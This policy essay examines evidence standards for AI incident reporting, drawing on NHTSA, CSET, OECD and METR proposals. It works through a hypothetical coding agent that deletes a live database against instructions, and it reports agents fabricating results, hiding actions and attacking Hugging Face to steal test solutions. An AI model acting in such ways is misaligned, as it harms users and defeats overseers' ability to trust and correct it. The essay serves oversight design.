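American road-safety officials have more experience with mandatory reports about automated systems. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order that requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles or driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human remains responsible. A driver-assistance crash can count if the system was on at any time during the 30 seconds before impact.

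Under the order, a carmaker has notice of a crash when it receives information from any source, inside or outside the company, including a news article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the information. If a driver writes that her car was steering itself when it hit a parked lorry, and the crash would otherwise qualify, the company can't delay its report until an engineer has read the car's data. Amendments in 2025 extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, which gives the company time for a first check but not much more.

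Under this rule, a report is a reason to investigate, much as a call from a patient's sister is for a drug-safety office. The rule also means that the published data mix crashes that a car recorded with crashes that somebody only described, so not every entry is a finding that the system was on.

In NHTSA's first summary, published in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes. The agency cautioned against using the figures to rank manufacturers, because companies had different numbers of equipped cars on the road and some cars automatically sent far more crash data to the manufacturer than others.

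Suppose two carmakers each have 100 crashes that meet the order's conditions. One receives automatic data from its cars and learns of 90. The other depends on complaints and insurance claims and learns of 20. The first will appear four and a half times as dangerous, although both had the same number of crashes and complied equally with the order. Because the order defines notice broadly, the second company cannot ignore a complaint, but it does not have to report the 80 crashes it never heard about.

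The second company's 20 reports may also be less accurate. A driver who has just hit a parked lorry may misremember whether the system was on, and she has a motive to say it was.

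## What evidence standard would suit AI incident reports?

Like NHTSA, an office that collects reports of AI incidents will receive a mixture of machine records and unverified accounts. It could adopt one of three rules. Under a first-hand rule, the office rejects all second-hand evidence. Under an equal-weight rule, it accepts everything and gives an eyewitness account the same weight as a newspaper story. Under a stated-basis rule, it also accepts everything, but every claim must come with an explanation of how its source knows it, and the office needs stronger evidence to make a finding than to open a file.

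*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal among seven dimensions of a reporting system's design. The evidence standard depends a good deal on that goal, since an office that only wants early warnings can accept more rumour than one that names the people at fault.

### The best case for each rule

The first-hand rule saves an office from tracing stories back to their source. If an agent fails at a company, the office hears from the engineer who was there, not from the dozen people she told. The rule is also fairer to anyone the report accuses, who can ask an eyewitness what was on the screen but can't usefully question someone who only heard about it. It also protects confidential material, because an employee who knows that the office wants only what she saw has less reason to collect colleagues' messages, customers'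 records or details of a security flaw to support her report.

Despite these benefits, an office that requires first-hand evidence will miss some failures. Suppose 100 agent failures happen in a year, eyewitnesses report 20 of them, and another 40 reach the office only through colleagues. Under the first-hand rule, the office learns of 20. If it accepts second-hand reports too, it learns of 60, but also receives, say, 30 false rumours. If each rumour takes two hours to dismiss, the office spends 60 hours to find 40 more failures, or 90 minutes each. This is a small burden unless every inquiry also means suspending an engineer.

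The equal-weight rule suits an office with few staff and an urgent question. If 40 customers of one coding agent report lost files in the same week, the office should warn the provider immediately and can work out later who saw what. The rule also stops officials from favouring an institution's records over outsiders' accounts, which is useful when the records are wrong. However, it counts one customer's story repeated by 39 others the same as 40 first-hand reports.

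The stated-basis rule keeps second-hand leads but lets the office discount them. The writer would note on the form, beside each main claim, whether they saw it, read it in a record, heard it from someone or worked it out, and who or what the source was. To make a finding, the office would look for the original witness or record, or explain why it could not get one. It would also need corroboration for any finding that blamed a person.

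This rule is an inference from other fields. The intelligence inspector general's 2019 form included a rough version of the question, and auditors rank evidence partly by how it reached them. Military analysts grade their reports, but don't record how the source knew. The rule depends on people answering carefully, and a tired engineer may tick "saw it" for everything. A long form may put people off, so one short question for each main claim is probably the practical limit.

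### A coding agent deletes a database

Suppose a company that runs a booking system for dental clinics uses a coding agent from an outside provider. An engineer asks the agent to clear out old test data and tells it not to touch the live database. She watches its commands on her screen. At 15:10 the agent deletes 41,000 live appointments. Two weeks earlier, the engineer had mistakenly entered the live database's address under the label "test" in a settings file.

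The engineer reports that the agent deleted the database after she had told it not to. She leaves out the settings file, either because she has forgotten it or is worried about her job. She tells a colleague about the deletion by phone, and the colleague messages the reporting office that the agent "ignored a direct order". The provider's log contains the delete command, its time, the address it went to and the text of the settings file, which the agent had read a minute earlier. When the engineer asks the agent why it ignored her, it answers that it put speed ahead of her instructions. A news site interviews the colleague and reports that a rogue agent destroyed the clinics' data on purpose.

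| Evidence | What observed the event | Retellings | Who could have altered the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's statement | The engineer, who saw the commands and the result | 0 | The engineer, who has a reason to leave out her own mistake |
| Colleague's message | The engineer, who phoned him | 1 | The colleague, or anyone who forwarded the message |
| Provider's log | The software that carried out the agent's commands | 0 | The provider's staff, or the agent if it can write to the log |
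| Agent's explanation | Nothing beyond what the log already contains | 1 at best | The engineer, through the wording of her question |
| News article | The engineer, by way of the colleague | 2 | The reporter, an editor, or whoever later updates the page |

The agent's explanation is the hardest to place, because the model may have composed it to fit a question that already assumed disobedience.

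| Question | First-hand rule | Equal-weight rule | Stated-basis rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent delete the live database? | Yes, if the engineer or the provider reports it | Yes | Yes |
| What caused the deletion? | Disobedience or the wrong address, depending on whether the office gets the log | Disobedience, by four sources to one | Probably the wrong address, if a rerun supports it |
| Why did the agent do it? | Unclear, because the rule does not settle whether an agent's explanation is first-hand | To save time, or on purpose | Not established |

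All three rules lead to the right conclusion about the deletion, but the first-hand rule does so only if someone eligible comes forward. If the engineer says nothing, the office rejects the colleague's message and the article, and nobody asks for the log. The result also depends on whether the first-hand rule applies to people or to evidence. A support technician at the provider can export the log, but he did not see the deletion happen. If the rule requires the person reporting to be an eyewitness, it excludes both him and the log, which is the best evidence. Under the stated-basis rule, the office would accept the technician's copy and compare it with the booking company's own database records, because a different organisation made those records.

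The equal-weight rule works worst for identifying the cause. The accounts from the engineer, the colleague, the agent and the article all attribute the deletion to disobedience, and only the log contains evidence that the cause was a wrong address. But the colleague and the article repeat the engineer's account, and her question may have prompted the agent's answer. All four accounts may therefore come from one person, who has an interest in the outcome. The stated-basis form would help to reveal this, because she saw the deletion but only inferred the disobedience.

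Investigators could then rerun the agent on copies of the system, 20 times with the wrong address in the settings file and 20 times with the right one. Suppose it deletes the live data 17 times with the wrong address and never with the right one. If the agent had a 15% chance of deleting live data with the right address, it would get through 20 runs without doing so only about 4% of the time. The wrong address would therefore be a well-supported cause. It may not be the only one, since asking the engineer to confirm might have stopped the command.

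Claims about why an agent acted need more evidence than claims about what it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model knowingly worked against its developers' intent. The post says that researchers who looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations, and it calls for more of this follow-up work, or "model forensics". These past cases are a good reason not to infer a motive from the damage, though they don't prove that the next case will have a benign explanation.

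In the database example, the wrong label is a benign explanation of this kind, though the clinics still lost their bookings. The office should record the agent's answer beside the exact question and make no finding about the agent's reasons. It could make such a finding if the agent had written in its chain of thought that the database was live and then deleted it anyway.

### What CSET would require

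Dixon and Frase (2024), researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, propose combining three kinds of reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy channel of their own. All reports would go to a body outside the company. Dixon and Frase argue that each kind of reporting has gaps when used alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare, and a database that relies on the public may not capture every incident.

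Under this plan, the provider, the engineer and a dentist whose patients arrived to find no appointments could each report the deleted database. The dentist's report is valuable because both companies may be unaware of the patients. But the office would have to recognise that all three reports describe the same incident.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes that mandatory reports cover near misses as well as actual harm. Each report would describe the type and severity of harm, the factors that may have contributed, the safeguards in place and the response. The public would get a shorter form with a description of the incident, the AI system and the circumstances. Companies would also submit documents about the system, its model and its training data.

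An investigator could learn from those documents what the coding agent was built to do and how its developer tested it. The documents would not contain the delete command or the settings file, because they describe a product rather than a particular session. The 2024 paper recommends exploring automatic data collection, which could fill this gap if it covered activity logs.

The required items also don't include how the reporter knows each fact, and even the reporter's identity is optional in some versions. Dixon and Frase recognise that some facts will emerge only later, and they recommend that an independent agency like the NTSB investigate significant incidents. The plan therefore separates reporting from investigating, but its list of items sets no standard of proof for the agency's conclusions.

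### What the OECD would require

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started from 88 possible items in four existing systems and kept 29. They intend countries to use the framework for both mandatory and voluntary reports, and anyone may submit one. Seven items are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to it
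- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the name and version of the AI system, and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional, so someone could submit a complete report without identifying the product. The office would then be unable to ask for a log.

Submitters use the form to state their connection to the incident, with choices that include user, affected person and employee of the developer. People who fit none of these can select "partial or substantial knowledge of the incident", which has first-hand knowledge and research as its examples. A passer-by who saw a robot hit someone and a student who read about it would tick the same box. The answer also applies to the whole report, so it would not show which parts an engineer saw and which she assumed.

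Requiring supporting material is a good idea, but a link is enough to meet the requirement. Someone filing a report could attach a news article based on an interview with them, and their account would appear to be corroborated.

Submitters have to reach a conclusion early because the question about the AI system's role is mandatory. They can choose one or more options, such as direct cause, contributing factor and human error. The engineer would probably select direct cause, while the provider, which has the log, would select human error. An office should treat both answers as opinions until it has investigated.

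Perset and colleagues let countries adapt the form and make more items mandatory. A country could keep the common format but require a date and a product name, and add a question about how the submitter knows each main claim. That question is again my inference from other fields, not an OECD proposal.

### METR's plan for investigations

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's July 2026 proposal for what companies should do once they know or suspect that their agent has misbehaved. Companies would log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the investigations. In May, METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by fabricating results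 or hiding what they had done.

The investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether agents deceived people, worked together or would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for a root cause, such as a training run that had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

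Nearly all the evidence METR wants is first-hand. Investigators would have complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they could test a suspected cause by removing part of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes (an ablation). For the booking company's agent, they might check whether training had rewarded it for clearing data quickly without confirming the address.

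METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so narrower early inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner. METR's plan, as The Decoder describes it, has no role for a customer or colleague who notices the problem first, and no rule for how sure investigators must be before they attribute a motive. The plan would work best alongside an intake system like the one CSET proposes, since Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

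The Hugging Face case also shows why claims about motives need this level of access. The Decoder reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions, in line with OpenAI's early account. Wijk and colleagues came to a different view after reading the transcripts.

### Do investigators need a legal right to logs?

Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI for data and work within the scope it had agreed to. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared this to an aircraft manufacturer limiting a crash investigation. The article calls for a regulator that can compel AI companies to hand over evidence.

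Congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that he could not be sure the attack was unprecedented because companies still report such incidents voluntarily. His statement overlooks a California law that has required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, though there is no general federal duty to report them. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, one of two bills that would create a framework for independent oversight.

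*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes involving the government earlier. Developers would have to make a national security case before deploying a frontier system and notify an agency of incidents. The agency would then help them change their safety procedures. The paper defends each step by pointing to similar American rules in other security-critical industries.

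The best argument against compulsion is that voluntary access can go deeper and start sooner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the "embedded evaluators" that both companies have promised to admit. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and talk to staff before anything goes wrong. An investigator who arrives with a legal order after an incident will have missed the chance to do this.

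But the company still sets the terms. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

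In the database example, a provider that feared bad publicity could refuse to release the log, leaving the office with only the engineer's story and copies of it. Or it could release the lines that show her mistake and withhold those that show the agent never asked for confirmation. Aviation investigators avoid this problem because they control the wreckage and the recorders. Investigators of serious AI incidents should similarly have a legal right to see the complete logs of the sessions involved, get a list of any other logs, and interview staff. For smaller incidents, a contract that entitles customers to the logs of their own sessions would probably be enough.

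### How long should companies keep logs?

A right to see logs is of little use if the company has already deleted them. Neither CSET's list of items nor the OECD's 29 criteria specifies how long to keep logs, and Ezell and colleagues have suggested only that logs from riskier uses should be kept longer. There is a serious case for deleting logs early, because a coding agent's log may contain patients' names, passwords and private conversations, and anyone who breaks into the archive gets all of them.

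Each extra month of keeping logs saves less evidence than the month before. Suppose half of all harmful deletions come to light within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. A company that keeps logs for 30 days would lose the evidence in 50% of cases. Keeping them for 90 days would reduce this to 12.5%, and 180 days to under 2%. Another six months would save very little more evidence but double the private material at risk. The real delays may be longer, especially for harm that nobody notices at once, so regulators would need data on them before choosing a retention period.

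A company could also keep most logs briefly and preserve particular ones when somebody reports a problem. A second-hand report would be enough, since preserving one session's log takes almost no effort and accuses nobody. If the colleague's message arrives on the third day, the provider can save the log right away, since it may be deleted before the engineer comes forward.

Some companies may prefer to delete conversations and keep only the commands. In the database example, that would preserve proof of the deletion but might destroy the text of the settings file, which explains the deletion. Redacting patients' details would protect privacy with less harm to the investigation.

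Logs of a developer's own tests should contain few customer conversations, so privacy is a weak reason to delete them early. METR's investigators would need old logs to find out how often similar behaviour had occurred during training.

### Do reporters need immunity?

An engineer who causes an incident by mislabelling a database knows more about the cause than anyone, but also has the most to lose by reporting it. A proposal hosted by the Federation of American Scientists calls for a federal AI incident system, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The system would allow confidentiality to encourage reports, and only government agencies would have access to sensitive details of AI systems. It is modelled partly on the systems of the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration.

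Confidentiality would help the colleague more than the engineer. If she was the only person watching the agent, her employer will know she wrote the report even without her name on it. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty because the FAA would have imposed it, but the engineer is afraid of her employer. A better model for her is the European aviation rule that generally stops employers from using a report against the person who filed it. A similar rule for AI incidents should not protect someone who knowingly lies or deletes the log, and aviation's exceptions for deliberate and reckless conduct would make sense here too.

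Companies also want protection from the lawsuits that McGregor blames for their silence. Full immunity would go too far, because the clinics would bear the loss and the provider would have less reason to add a confirmation prompt. A law could instead keep the company's incident report out of lawsuits but leave the original log available, so the clinics could still prove what the agent did. American law makes a similar distinction between the NTSB's conclusions and an airline's own records.

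Immunity would probably not bring in most of the missing reports, judging by the hospitals that promised not to punish staff. Some engineers will stay silent even with good protection, and the office will then depend on reports from colleagues who were not there.
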